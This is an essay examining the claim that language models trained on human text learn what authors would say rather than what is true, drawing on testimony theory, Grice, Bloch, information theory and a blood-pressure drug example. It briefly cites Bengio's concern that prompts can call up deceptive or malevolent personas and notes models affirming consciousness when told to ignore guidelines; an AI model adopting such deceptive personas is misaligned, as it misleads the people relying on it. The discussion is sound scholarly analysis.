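# Why all training text is testimony: the argument that predicting text means predicting speakers

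## The argument in five steps

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Its developers run an enormous amount of writing through an adjustable network and change the network's settings until it gives high probability to the words that do come next. People wrote most of that writing. Several researchers have concluded that, because someone's beliefs, interests and mistakes shaped every sentence, a model that predicts the sentences learns what authors would say, which is different from learning what is true.

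Philosophers call a person's statement testimony when it is offered to others as information. According to this argument, a language model has only testimony to learn from. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) qualifies this, arguing that the model "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The model's output derives from people telling each other things, but nobody is accountable for that output in the way a witness is accountable for a statement.

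Where authors are mostly right, a model of their opinions does nearly as well as a model of the facts. The two models differ where authors share a mistake. For decades, mathematicians believed that square-grid arrangements were essentially the best way to place points in the plane so that many pairs lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, a model built by OpenAI (2026) disproved this. An accurate report of expert opinion before then would have repeated the mistake.

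### Next-word training and its penalty

A model's corpus is the text developers train it on. The corpus of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is well documented. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the mixture for the main stage of training holds 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. For the web portion, the developers started with 252.6 billion crawled documents and discarded most of them, removing spam, adult sites, pages clogged with symbols, pages in languages other than English, and many duplicates. They then ran a classifier that scores pages by their resemblance to examples the developers had picked as good. None of these filters checks a page's claims against the things they describe.

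Next-word training goes through the corpus one token at a time. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives the next word a probability of 0.44 of being "all", 0.33 of being "the", 0.15 of being "your" and 0.08 of being "that". The next word in the corpus is "all". The penalty, known as log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, here −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the next word had been "that", the penalty would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The penalty is zero when the model gives the right word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to lower the average penalty, over trillions of tokens.

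Jurafsky and Martin call the next word in the corpus "the correct answer", but "correct" here means only that the word is the one on the page. In their examples, a model can learn from sentences in the corpus that the square root of 4 is 2 and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. It can also learn to associate professors with male pronouns from sentences that begin "The professor said that he". Learning this association lowers the model's penalty in the same way as learning the facts.

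A model trained like this can also write by picking a word according to its probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Commercial chat assistants go through further training, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on people's preferences between responses. Both stages also depend on human judgement, so they do not obviously take the model outside the argument.

### The steps, and a drug

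Suppose a company sells a drug for high blood pressure, and the corpus contains three documents relevant to whether it works. The first is a laboratory log of readings from an automatic blood-pressure monitor, each with a patient number and a time. The second is a note in which a doctor has written that the patient feels better and will stay on the drug. The third is the company's brochure, in which the marketing department has written "The drug works".

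The argument then runs as follows.

1. Somebody wrote every sentence in the corpus.
2. What a person writes depends on the facts only through what that person believes, wants and gets wrong.
3. Training rewards a match with what somebody wrote.
4. So the best predictor is one that models authors.
5. So the model's outputs are what an author would say, and not what is so.

The brochure fits this almost perfectly. Whoever wrote it wanted to sell the drug, and might well have written the same three words after a failed trial. The doctor's note is more closely connected to the drug, but still only through the doctor, who saw one patient, perhaps expected an improvement, and perhaps credited the drug with the effect of a change of diet. The log fits less well, because a machine produced the numbers and people only decided whom to measure, kept the file and put it where a web crawler could find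 it.

Scoring the brochure's sentence by hand shows what the third step means. Say a model gives 0.5 to "The" as the opening word, then 0.4 to "drug", then 0.8 to "works". The penalties are 0.69, 0.92 and 0.22, which add up to 1.83. A rival model agrees on the first two words but gives "works" only 0.1, because it leans towards "fails". It pays 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30, a total of 3.91. Now suppose that the drug does nothing. The rival leaned towards the truth and paid more than twice as much for it, and no term in the sum would change if the drug were a triumph. (These probabilities are invented; any others would make the same point.)

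### Who has argued for it

The clearest statement of the author-centred view comes from Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, written when GPT-3 was current. Web text, on his account, comes mostly from people, each of whom had a particular state of mind at the time and was trying to achieve something by writing. He borrows a standard model of action from philosophy to spell this out. An author has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D about how it should be. Out of these the author forms an intention I to communicate something, and out of the intention comes an utterance U:

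(B, D) ~ p(B, D), then I ~ p(I | B, D), then U ~ p(U | I).

The corpus contains only the utterances. In this picture, a language model is a smoothed version of the distribution of U. The state of the world does not appear in the three expressions, but it influenced the observations from which the author formed B. This is the second step of the argument in symbols.

Andreas concedes in a footnote that this picture is simplified, since some text has no particular communicative intention behind it and some comes from automated processes. Automated text has become much more common since he wrote. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining the Trinity models. But about 6.5 trillion of those tokens came from methods that rephrase web text, and rephrased text still derives indirectly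 from a human author. A rephrased brochure, for example, still contains the maker's claim.

Andreas gives an example of why predicting words should lead to modelling authors. A model has begun a sentence with "The best evidence that rutabagas are", and happens to pick "sentient" as the next word. To continue plausibly, it has to infer what else someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe. The belief is false and rare in the corpus, and knowledge of vegetables doesn't help much.

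He also ran a small experiment with an imaginary encyclopedia that has three types of author in equal numbers. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions the author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, with no indication of who had written which. When he sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the remaining 36% only with an O author. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Setting that internal state to the average for A articles made the network produce A propositions 89% of the time. Andreas also describes a similar result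 from real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and found a single unit whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable.

This is good evidence that next-word training can produce a model of authors, but weaker evidence that the model contains nothing else. Andreas generated every article in the encyclopedia from a list of beliefs, so no real elephants influenced whether an article said that elephants are not small. If his authors had looked at elephants and sometimes misjudged them, the elephants' real size would have helped to predict what all three types of author wrote. Andreas draws the strong conclusion that, when a corpus's authors disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, since beliefs belong only to the individual authors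 it models in a given context.

Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher, applies the argument to AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, briefly states the third and fourth steps: people typically wrote the training texts, so the model learns how a human would continue them, and the prompt tends to call up a particular human persona. He worries because some of those personas are deceptive or malevolent. He starts from the same premises in *Introducing LawZero*, the 2025 announcement of his non-profit research organisation, where he proposes as a remedy an AI that treats what people say or write as data to explain, "not taken as truths but as observations of their actions". He compares this AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

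### The gap before the last step

That comparison suggests where the argument is weak. A psychologist models people and can still tell a client's delusion from the facts. Even if the best predictor models authors, it does not follow that it can output only what an author would say.

Whether the drug lowers blood pressure makes a large difference to the numbers in the log, some difference to the doctor's note, and perhaps very little to the brochure. If a network had somehow worked out the answer, its prediction penalty would be lower on the log and slightly lower on the note. So the best predictor of all three documents would model the doctor, the marketing department, and the drug itself.

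Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023) that training pushes a model to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who knows someone well enough can play that person's mistakes on stage without sharing them. He also notes that the internet contains the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about a given day's events. Predicting these well takes more than knowing how scientists and journalists write.

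In a critical reply under the essay, a commenter accepts that the task can demand more than human ability but objects to inferring how a model works from its penalty. A real network has limited resources, and often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to emulate the process that led to it. In the brochure example, the network would emulate the salesman's reasoning and keep no separate record of the drug. The objection seems right, and it limits what Yudkowsky's argument can establish. His argument still defeats the inference to the fifth step, which holds only if a good predictor of authors is unlikely, or unable, to represent the facts as well. Experiments are needed to find out whether any particular model does represent them.

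The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the model answers any question by continuing a text as its likely author would. The conclusion then follows even for a model that contains the facts about the drug, because no question makes the model answer from those facts.

The premise comes close to describing how a plain next-word model works. Jurafsky and Martin explain question answering this way: the user supplies a question followed by "A:", and the model works out which words are likely to come next. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise says that the numbers inside the model measure how likely a continuation is, not how likely a claim is to be true. If such a model is asked to complete the brochure, it will likely write that the drug works, and if it is asked to complete the log, it will write plausible readings, but in neither case has it been asked whether the drug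 works.

Results from TruthfulQA, which Andreas discusses, show how much the wording of a request matters. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the test from questions to which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the model answered truthfully about 38% of the time. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had deliberated carefully and wanted to be truthful, the figure rose to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. The model was the same throughout, and none of the prompts contained information about the test questions. So on about a fifth of the questions, the model could give a true answer that it did not give with the ordinary prompt.

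This need not refute the fifth step, because Professor Smith is an author too. The better prompt may only have swapped a careless author for a careful one, and the professor's answers were still wrong 42% of the time. Avoiding authors altogether would require a form of question that doesn't request somebody's text. LawZero proposes to create one by marking the training data, so that a record that someone claimed X stays separate from the statement X. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states that the marking also matters when a question is asked, because a query phrased as a communication act, meaning a record that someone said something, "would only tell us what a human would say".

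Even if the premise about questioning holds, the author a model imitates need not be a single person. In *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, Owain Evans suggests, partly speculatively, that a model answering without step-by-step reasoning draws on many human answers and gives more weight to the kinds of source that tend to be right. If he is right, such a model can be more accurate than most of the people it learned from, much as an average of many forecasts beats most forecasters, and what an author would say becomes a rather good guide to what is true. Evans adds that the method fails where nearly everyone has the same bias. For example, a thousand doctors' notes about the drug provide very little evidence if all the doctors relied on the brochure instead of observing their own patients.

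## Which texts are testimony

The argument starts from the claim that somebody wrote every sentence in the corpus. Hardly anyone would dispute this if it meant only that a person had a hand in every file, but very little would follow from it. The claim matters because it leads us to treat each sentence as somebody's word on a subject, which is roughly what philosophers mean by testimony. Philosophers disagree about how much of what people write counts as testimony.

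### A narrow definition and a broad one

The narrow definition comes from C. A. J. Coady's 1992 book. He started from courtroom testimony and removed the features specific to courts, such as the formal recognition of the witness. Caraway (1994), in *Testimony*, a review of the book, lists the three conditions that result. First, the statement must be evidence for what it states, and the speaker must offer it as evidence. Second, the speaker must have the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly. Third, the statement must bear on a disputed or unresolved question and be addressed to people who need evidence about it.

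Peter Graham finds this too strict. On his broader definition, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, a person testifies by offering a statement as evidence that it is true, even if the speaker is incompetent or the audience has no use for the information. Jennifer Lackey's definition is broader still. According to Miranda Fricker's *Group Testimony?*, Lackey also counts words that a hearer reasonably takes as conveying information, including words the hearer only overhears.

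Suppose the marketing department that wrote the blood-pressure drug's brochure knew nothing about the trials and would have written "The drug works" whatever their result. Then the department was not competent to judge, and its statement is no evidence that the drug works. The brochure is therefore testimony on Graham's definition but not on Coady's. A web corpus contains plenty of writing like this, and on Coady's narrow definition the first step is false of all of it. The excluded texts have the weakest connection to the facts, so their exclusion should not encourage anyone who hopes that models learn the facts.

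Coady wanted to explain how people gain knowledge from each other, so he had reason to include a standard of quality in his definition of testimony. The argument about language models is at least as much about error as about knowledge, so it works only if bad testimony still counts as testimony. Caraway compares testimony to arguments, which can be invalid and still be arguments. She suggests leaving competence out of the definition and using it, along with sincerity, to judge how good a piece of testimony is.

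Lackey's definition is too broad for this argument. It lets a hearer's reasonable interpretation make words testimony, so calling a text testimony implies nothing about what its author believed or wanted, and the argument's second step is entirely about what authors believe and want. Graham's definition is the most useful here because it includes the brochure but still requires a person offering information.

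### Photographs, tree stumps and kitchen waste

Philosophers and historians had other ways of separating what people tell us from what we find out for ourselves. Grice (1957) begins *Meaning* with two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots on the skin can mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full. It makes no sense to say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have it. But the three rings can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. Grice calls the meaning of the spots natural and that of the rings non-natural.

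To find out what non-natural meaning requires, Grice compares two ways of letting Mr X know that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X: showing him a photograph of the two of them, or drawing him a picture. The photograph would have made Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. The drawing has the same effect only if he thinks that someone is trying to inform him, and isn't just doodling. Grice concludes that people mean something non-naturally when they intend to produce a belief by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. On this account the drawing has non-natural meaning and the photograph doesn't, even though someone showed it to Mr X on purpose. Grice also gives the example of a man who leaves out the china his daughter has broken so that his wife will see it, which lets her know what happened without telling her.

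Testimony works like the drawing. A reader who learned that someone had typed "The drug works" to try out a font would no longer have a reason to believe it. The automatic blood-pressure log works like the photograph. It is a trace, a mark that carries information about the world whether or not anyone meant to convey it. Traces can still mislead. If a faulty cuff records 150 when the patient's pressure is 120, the reading reflects the fault as well as the patient, and someone has to work that out.

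Edward Craig separates informants from mere sources of information, based on how people treat each other, and argues that the concept of knowledge is tied to informants. Clocks, barometers and tree stumps are sources of information, and people can be too. In Fricker's example, a friend comes home from a match with a sunburned nose, which is evidence that the afternoon was sunny. If he then tells a companion that he forgot his sun cream, and somebody upstairs overhears, he is an informant to the companion but only a source of information to the eavesdropper. Part of the difference is that an informant can "know what the inquirer is up to" and so can respond to the need behind a question (Craig, quoted in MacBain 2004, *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*).

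A language model in training is always an eavesdropper, because the text it learns from was written for other people. The doctor wrote the note for colleagues, and the marketing department wrote the brochure for customers. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* likewise places the model outside the exchange, where it cannot act as a hearer who trusts a speaker. Craig's distinction between informants and sources therefore can't divide a corpus, because every author in it is at most a source for the model. The distinction does show that a sentence can be testimony to its intended readers while a third party does more than believe or disbelieve it, as when an eavesdropper learns about the weather from a remark about sun cream.

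The French medievalist Marc Bloch was writing *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien* in 1942, and it was published after his death. In it, he sorts documents by what their makers wanted. Herodotus wrote so that people would not forget great deeds, so a historian who reads him for information is doing what he hoped for. The Egyptians who put guides to the afterlife into tombs were writing for the dead and the gods. A prehistoric lake-dweller who threw kitchen waste into the water wanted to keep his hut clean. Bloch calls such people as the Egyptians and the lake-dweller "témoins malgré eux", witnesses in spite of themselves, and reports that historians have come to rely on them more and more. He doesn't think they are always honest, since forged papal bulls are common and merchants lied in their letters, but they did not design their lies to fool posterity.

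An intended account can also be unintended evidence about something else. Bloch estimates that at least three-quarters of the lives of saints from the early Middle Ages contain nothing solid about the saints. But they are invaluable evidence of how people lived and thought at the time of writing, which the writers had no wish to explain. Ginzburg (2016), in *Unintentional Revelations*, quotes Bloch calling this way of reading "a victory of intelligence over mere facts".

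Bloch's distinction differs from Grice's. A merchant who writes to tell his partner a price means it non-naturally and is testifying to the partner, but he is an unwitting witness to the historian who reads the letter centuries later. Much of the web is similar. People wrote forum posts and bug reports to inform one another, without thinking of language models. They are unwitting witnesses in Bloch's sense, but their posts are still testimony.

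### Eight hard cases

Here is how the narrow and the broad definition classify some texts that a corpus might contain.

| Text | Testimony for Coady? | Testimony for Graham? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic thermometer log | No | No |
| Error message from a compiler | No | No |
| Chess moves that a player wrote down | Yes, if someone needs the record | Yes |
| Table of primes that a mathematician compiled | Yes | Yes |
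| Novel | No | No |
| Question | No | No |
| Lie by someone who knows the facts | Yes | Yes |
| Factual claim in an advertisement | Often not | Yes |

An automatic thermometer log is not testimony, because nobody states anything in it. The instrument would record the same numbers if everyone responsible for it were gone. But if a technician reads the dial every hour and writes the temperature in a file for others to use, that file is testimony, even if it contains the same numbers as the automatic log. Whether a text is testimony depends on how it was produced, which may not be clear from the text itself.

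Compiler output is harder to classify. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form that a computer can run, and it might print that a variable on line 12 has no declaration. A programmer chose the words of that English sentence, probably years earlier and certainly without looking at line 12. Grice had a similar difficulty with traffic lights. He was willing to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it very unnatural to say that the Corporation, which ran the lights, meant this by it. He settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". The programmer's intentions explain the wording of the compiler's message, but the message appears because of the code on line 12, so it is a trace when used as evidence about that line.

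Chess moves aren't statements, since a player who pushes a pawn asserts nothing. A written list of moves, however, is in effect a statement that the players made them in that order. It is testimony if a player wrote it down and a trace if a chess server recorded it automatically. Either way, a large collection of games may show that one opening loses more often than another, a fact that none of the players had noticed and no one testified to. Bloch says much the same of a feature of language, or a rule of law, that survives in an old text. The historian can observe it directly, without relying on another person to interpret it.

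Readers can check some testimony without relying on its author. A person who compiles a table of primes vouches for every entry, so the table is testimony, but if it lists 91, anyone can find the mistake by dividing 91 by 7 to get 13. The same division would catch the mistake in a table generated by a program, where nobody testified to the entries.

Novelists don't offer their statements as evidence that the events took place, so their books are not testimony about the characters. The books may still be excellent unintended evidence about what people ate and how they travelled. But Melville interrupts the story of *Moby-Dick* with a chapter on the classification of whales, and it isn't obvious whether he is informing his readers there. Questions don't state anything, but "When did they withdraw the drug?" reveals that the person asking believes they withdrew it. Lackey's definition of testimony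 might be broad enough to include that. Graham's isn't, because the person was asking for information, not offering it.

A lie is testimony. Coady left sincerity out of his definition of courtroom testimony because insincere testimony is still testimony, and Caraway observes that the same reasoning applies outside the courtroom, though she notes that he brings honesty back in when he discusses competence. In an advertisement, "The drug works" is a statement, and it is testimony on Graham's definition even if the advertiser has no idea whether it is true. A slogan like "Feel young again" isn't a statement, so neither definition applies.

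### Text that models wrote

Corpora now also include text that other language models generated. Most of the synthetic text for the Trinity models rephrases web pages, so it derives from human authors' claims. It is less clear that anyone was making a claim in the remaining synthetic text, which amounts to at least 1.5 trillion tokens.

The lack of an accountable witness is a good reason to deny that this text is testimony. Unless a person adopts it, readers have nobody to ask about the basis for its claims, and nobody will correct its mistakes later.

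Grice's account of meaning leads to the same conclusion. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton reconstructs the argument in order to criticise it. On this argument, genuine language use requires communicative intentions of the kind Grice described, and models don't genuinely use language because they have no such intentions. Leighton agrees that models lack these intentions but denies that language use always requires them. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on some paper, meaning nothing by it, a passer-by can still reasonably use the note as information about the weather. Leighton thinks models respond to the norms of language, for example by adjusting when corrected, but aren't answerable for what they produce. This is a plausible defence of the idea that models take part in linguistic practice, but it doesn't make them testifiers, because testifying also involves offering someone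 a statement as evidence.

Some philosophers accept testimony from machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Green's example of an automated call from a credit card company that warns a customer about suspicious activity. The customer learns the same thing in the same way as if an employee had called, and Green thinks putting the resulting beliefs in different categories would be needlessly complicated. The standard reply is that testimony is a speech act, which a machine that knows nothing can't perform. Green may well be right about the customer's belief, but the first step of the argument is about where texts come from. The call's origin resembles that of the compiler's message, since a pattern of transactions triggered wording that someone had prepared in advance.

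Freiman (2023) argues that a chatbot's output is neither testimony nor an instrument reading. Treating a chatbot as an instrument acknowledges that it isn't human, but the analysis of instruments covers people reading signs and indicators, while chatbot users read sentences. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* reports Ruyant's view that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe, which would make them fiction, like a novel. Ruyant also grants that the text becomes real emails, news and scientific prose when people adopt it as their own.

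That concession seems to point to the right dividing line, which is whether someone has adopted the text. If a doctor has a model draft a note, reads it and signs it, the note is the doctor's testimony. If the owner of a website publishes ten thousand generated pages unread, the owner is perhaps offering them as information in a weak sense, but has no belief about what most of them say. A text that no one has adopted is not testimony.

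Unadopted text isn't necessarily a trace of its subject, as a thermometer log is. A model's sentence about the drug depends on a patient's blood pressure only through earlier sentences about the drug. Models' statements about themselves are an extreme case. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that models usually deny being conscious, may affirm it when prompted to ignore their guidelines, and often describe a human lifestyle when asked for a diary. She applies two conditions from the philosophy of testimony, reference (whether the words are about the thing in question) and causation (whether that thing brought them about). Base models, which have had only next-word training, produce reports that fail the reference condition. After further training, the reports still change with the framing of the question and show no dependence on the model's internal state. Such text is mainly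 a trace of the training that produced it and a poor guide to its apparent subject.

So the first step is literally false of some machine-written text, but this barely weakens the argument. A new model trained on that text learns what an older model would write after learning from people's writing, which is usually further from the facts. The text is also harder for readers to judge. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge to them. How much that matters depends on the text. If a model writes down two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer. But if a model invents a soldier's memoir, the memoir has almost no value as evidence about the war.

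### Did somebody author the thermometer log?

A defender of the first step can reply that even instrument data has an author. Somebody decided to record blood pressure and not strokes, chose the patients, labelled the columns and put the file online. This is true, and Bloch would agree that it matters, since he insists that documents end up in archives through human causes. He advises anyone writing the history of a French village to begin by asking who its lord was in 1789. If the lord was a church, the state confiscated its papers along with its land, and they have probably survived. Peasant communities seldom kept archives until late, so the village's history has to come largely from the lord's files, however accurate each file may be.

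Selection can mislead badly even when every record is accurate. Suppose the drug does nothing, and blood pressure happens to fall in 100 patients and rise in another 100. The company publishes every log that shows a fall but only one in five of those that show a rise. The public then sees 100 falls and 20 rises. Because 83% of the published logs show a fall, the drug appears to work.

Still, the company chose only which logs to publish, and the numbers in them came from the patients' blood pressure. Someone who learned the company's rule could correct for it, because 20 published rises at a rate of one in five imply about 100 rises in all, as many as the falls. No calculation can recover the trial results from the brochure's claim that the drug works. Grice's photograph is like the logs. The photographer chose where to point the camera and when to show Mr X the result, quite possibly out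 of malice, but Mr X can know all this and still learn something about his wife.

The reply about instruments therefore supports the weak claim that somebody selected every text in the corpus. This is close to true, even for machine-written text, since developers decide what to include. But people also select the fossils in a museum and the measurements in a physics journal, and selecting them doesn't turn that evidence into opinion.

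The argument needs a strong claim, that every text expresses a belief of its author. Its second step is that facts influence what a person writes *only* through what that person believes, wants and gets wrong. The log is a counterexample, because the patient's blood pressure reaches the file through a cuff and a cable. Taken literally, the strong claim is also false of lies, novels and questions, but a defender can accept those exceptions. Liars choose their words with their own beliefs in mind, and novelists draw on their beliefs about how people behave. The argument would still work if everything a text reveals about the world had first passed through some author's mind.

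Even this milder version of the strong claim is false of automatic logs, compiler messages and the chess opening whose weakness no player had noticed, but it is true of much ordinary prose. The usual breakdowns of a corpus don't separate these two kinds of material. A single page of an academic PDF, for example, may contain both a table of instrument readings and a paragraph in which the scientists explain what they believe the readings show.

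## How facts reach the page through an author

According to the argument's second step, facts reach ordinary prose only by way of the author, along a chain of three variables. W is the fact, for example whether the blood-pressure drug works. B is what the author believes about it. U is the utterance, the sentence the author writes. The author's interests, D, act on the last link:

W → B → U ← D

Andreas's model of an author begins with beliefs and desires and leaves out the world (W). In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) put the world back at the start of the chain and ask when the frequency of statements in text will match the frequency of events. They show that the two will match if authors have correct beliefs and report them faithfully. Even honest authors can fail to meet the second condition. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and many authors who know this each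 predict one toss. If each author wants the best chance of being right, they will all write "heads", and the resulting text will contain no tails even though every author has an accurate belief about the coin.

### How much one sentence can carry

Information theory offers a way to measure what gets lost along the chain. The mutual information I(W;U) is the average amount by which learning U reduces uncertainty about W. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The data-processing inequality states that

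I(W;U) ≤ I(W;B).

It holds whenever U depends on W only through B, so that for any given belief, the fact makes no further difference to what the author writes. The proof takes two lines. The information that B and U together provide about W can be split up in two ways:

I(W;B) + I(W;U | B) = I(W;U) + I(W;B | U).

The second term on the left is zero, because U gives no further information about W once B is known. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

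Suppose the drug is as likely to work as not, so there is one bit of uncertainty. The author believes the truth 80% of the time and writes what he believes 90% of the time. His sentence is true if he is right and candid (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or if he is wrong and writes the opposite of what he thinks (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), for a total of 74%. His belief carries about 0.28 bits of information about the drug, and his sentence about 0.17. A reader who knows nothing else should move from 50% to 74% confidence in what the sentence says.

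The author in this example is equally candid whatever the belief, but commercial interests make authors less candid about beliefs that would hurt sales. A copywriter whose beliefs are also right 80% of the time might always write "The drug works" when she believes it, and write it 60% of the time when she believes the drug fails. She would then write it 92% of the time if the drug works and 68% of the time if it doesn't, so reading it should raise a reader's confidence only from 50% to about 57%. If she writes that the drug doesn't work, the reader should be 80% confident that she is right, because she never writes this unless she believes it. On average her sentence carries about 0.07 bits of information about whether the drug works, and it would carry none if she praised the drug whatever she believed.

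The inequality therefore puts a ceiling on what a sentence can reveal, and the ceiling can be high. A perfectly informed and candid author passes on the whole bit. So does a perfectly informed author who always writes the opposite of the truth, provided the reader knows about the habit. Even if the second step is entirely correct, it doesn't follow that text contains little information about the facts, only that each sentence contains no more than its author's belief did. (Several authors with separate evidence can together provide more than any one of them.)

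The condition on the inequality can also easily fail. If the company commissions a brochure only after a successful trial, the brochure's existence is evidence about the drug even if the copywriter has never heard of the trial, because whoever commissioned it believed the trial had succeeded.

### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey's best-known example has the same structure. A devout schoolteacher, Stella, believes the story of creation in Genesis is literally true. She thinks most of the evidence is against this belief and that she holds it by faith. Because she is committed to keeping her religion out of the classroom, she teaches her pupils what biologists say about evolution, and they seem to gain knowledge that she doesn't have herself.

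Lackey uses the case to argue against what she calls the belief view of testimony, on which a speaker passes a belief to the hearer, along with whatever justification it has. On this view, hearers can't come to know something from a speaker's testimony unless the speaker knows it. Lackey prefers a statement view, on which the statement's reliability matters, whatever the speaker believes. In a review of her book *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) finds the case convincing and distinguishes reliability as a believer from reliability as a speaker.

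The usual reply is that somebody earlier in the chain did believe it. Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, argues that speakers can pass on what others know, and that the case shows only that the belief view needs better wording. Lackey objects that Stella would then not be the source of the children's knowledge. Faulkner answers that "source" has two senses. Stella is the source of the children's belief, but that belief counts as knowledge because her lesson connects them to someone who knows.

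The argument about language models depends less on who is right about the word "knowledge" than on which belief belongs in the middle of the chain. Stella would believe in Genesis however species had originated, so her belief about their origin carries no information about it, but her sentences do carry some. The inequality therefore fails if B is her own belief, but it holds if B is the biologists' beliefs, which only adds a link to the chain. Stella also has accurate beliefs about what biologists say, and she consults these when she plans a lesson. So the second step still holds in her case if "what that person believes" includes beliefs about what other people have found out.

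Zimmerman doubts that the case tells us much about ordinary testimony, since people who conscientiously assert truths they don't believe are far rarer than liars and flatterers. Creationist biology teachers are indeed rare, but writing things down without any opinion about them is probably very common on the web. Someone can copy a town's population from a census table into an encyclopedia without having a view about the town, and so can the translator who puts the article into Portuguese. Each copy is a further link, which can lose information but never add any. If a thousand websites copy the author's sentence about the drug, together they still provide only 0.17 bits.

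Another of Lackey's cases seems like a more radical exception. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her mistake each kind of animal for the next one on a list, and surgery has altered her so that she always names the animal before the one she thinks she saw. The two faults cancel, so she always names the right animal. Faulkner accepts that people could learn about animals from her, but only in the way they learn the temperature from a thermometer. Bertha still fits the chain, because the animal determines her belief and the belief determines her words. All her beliefs on the subject are false, but they preserve the information about what she saw. The second step concerns what a sentence depends on, and a sentence can depend on the facts through a mistaken belief as long as the mistake is regular.

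### Content that the author did not choose

In other cases, a fact can reach the page without anyone believing it. One of Yudkowsky's examples in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* is a list, which probably exists somewhere on the internet, where each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes, such as 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever made the list could choose the primes, but once the product is on the page, arithmetic determines the rest of the line. Another example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function scrambles a text into a short string. This is quick to do but infeasible to reverse if the function is a good one. If a program printed these lists, nobody had beliefs about the individual lines.

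In both examples, writing the text is far easier than predicting it. The person who made the list of products only had to multiply, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to factorise. A model of the author wouldn't help it, however detailed, but a little arithmetic would. A product that ends in 3 must come from primes that end in 1 and 3, or in 7 and 9, so after "8,633, 89" the next number has to end in 7. A network that learned this pattern would get a lower penalty. Yudkowsky concedes that a GPT won't factorise products of large primes, so facts can determine what a text contains even when no real network could work it out.

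He also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, where the scientist didn't choose the numbers either. These are a different kind of case, because a scientist who types in a result by hand believes that the instrument showed it. The chain from fact to belief to utterance is intact and loses very little information. If a trial has two equally likely outcomes and the scientist reports the right one 99% of the time, the report carries about 0.92 bits about the outcome, compared with 0.17 for the author in the drug example. Even a faithful report may carry much less information about whether the drug works, because the trial may have been badly run.

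### What authors reveal without meaning to

Authors also reveal facts they didn't intend to tell anyone. Gordon and Van Durme collected several forms of this in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) while looking for ways to extract common sense from text. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily. "The tree had no branches" would hardly be worth writing unless trees generally had them.

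These sentences still depend on belief, since the person with sore legs believes that people have two of them, but they mostly avoid the influence of the author's interests. The copywriter has a reason to slant the claim that the drug works, but she may not think about the assumptions in the small print. If the brochure advises patients to ask about a second medicine "when your blood pressure stays high", it shows that the company expects this to happen. Bloch's historians read the lives of saints in the same way.

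### What people leave out

The branchless tree example also shows why counting sentences is a risky way to learn about the world. People seldom write that a tree has branches, because their readers already know it. Gordon and Van Durme used the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between reality and its description in text. They measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. People wrote "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". They mentioned heads 400 times as often as spleens, although nearly everyone has one of each.

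The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but by their count the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is roughly 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. The comparison is crude because the web text also covers other countries and years, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

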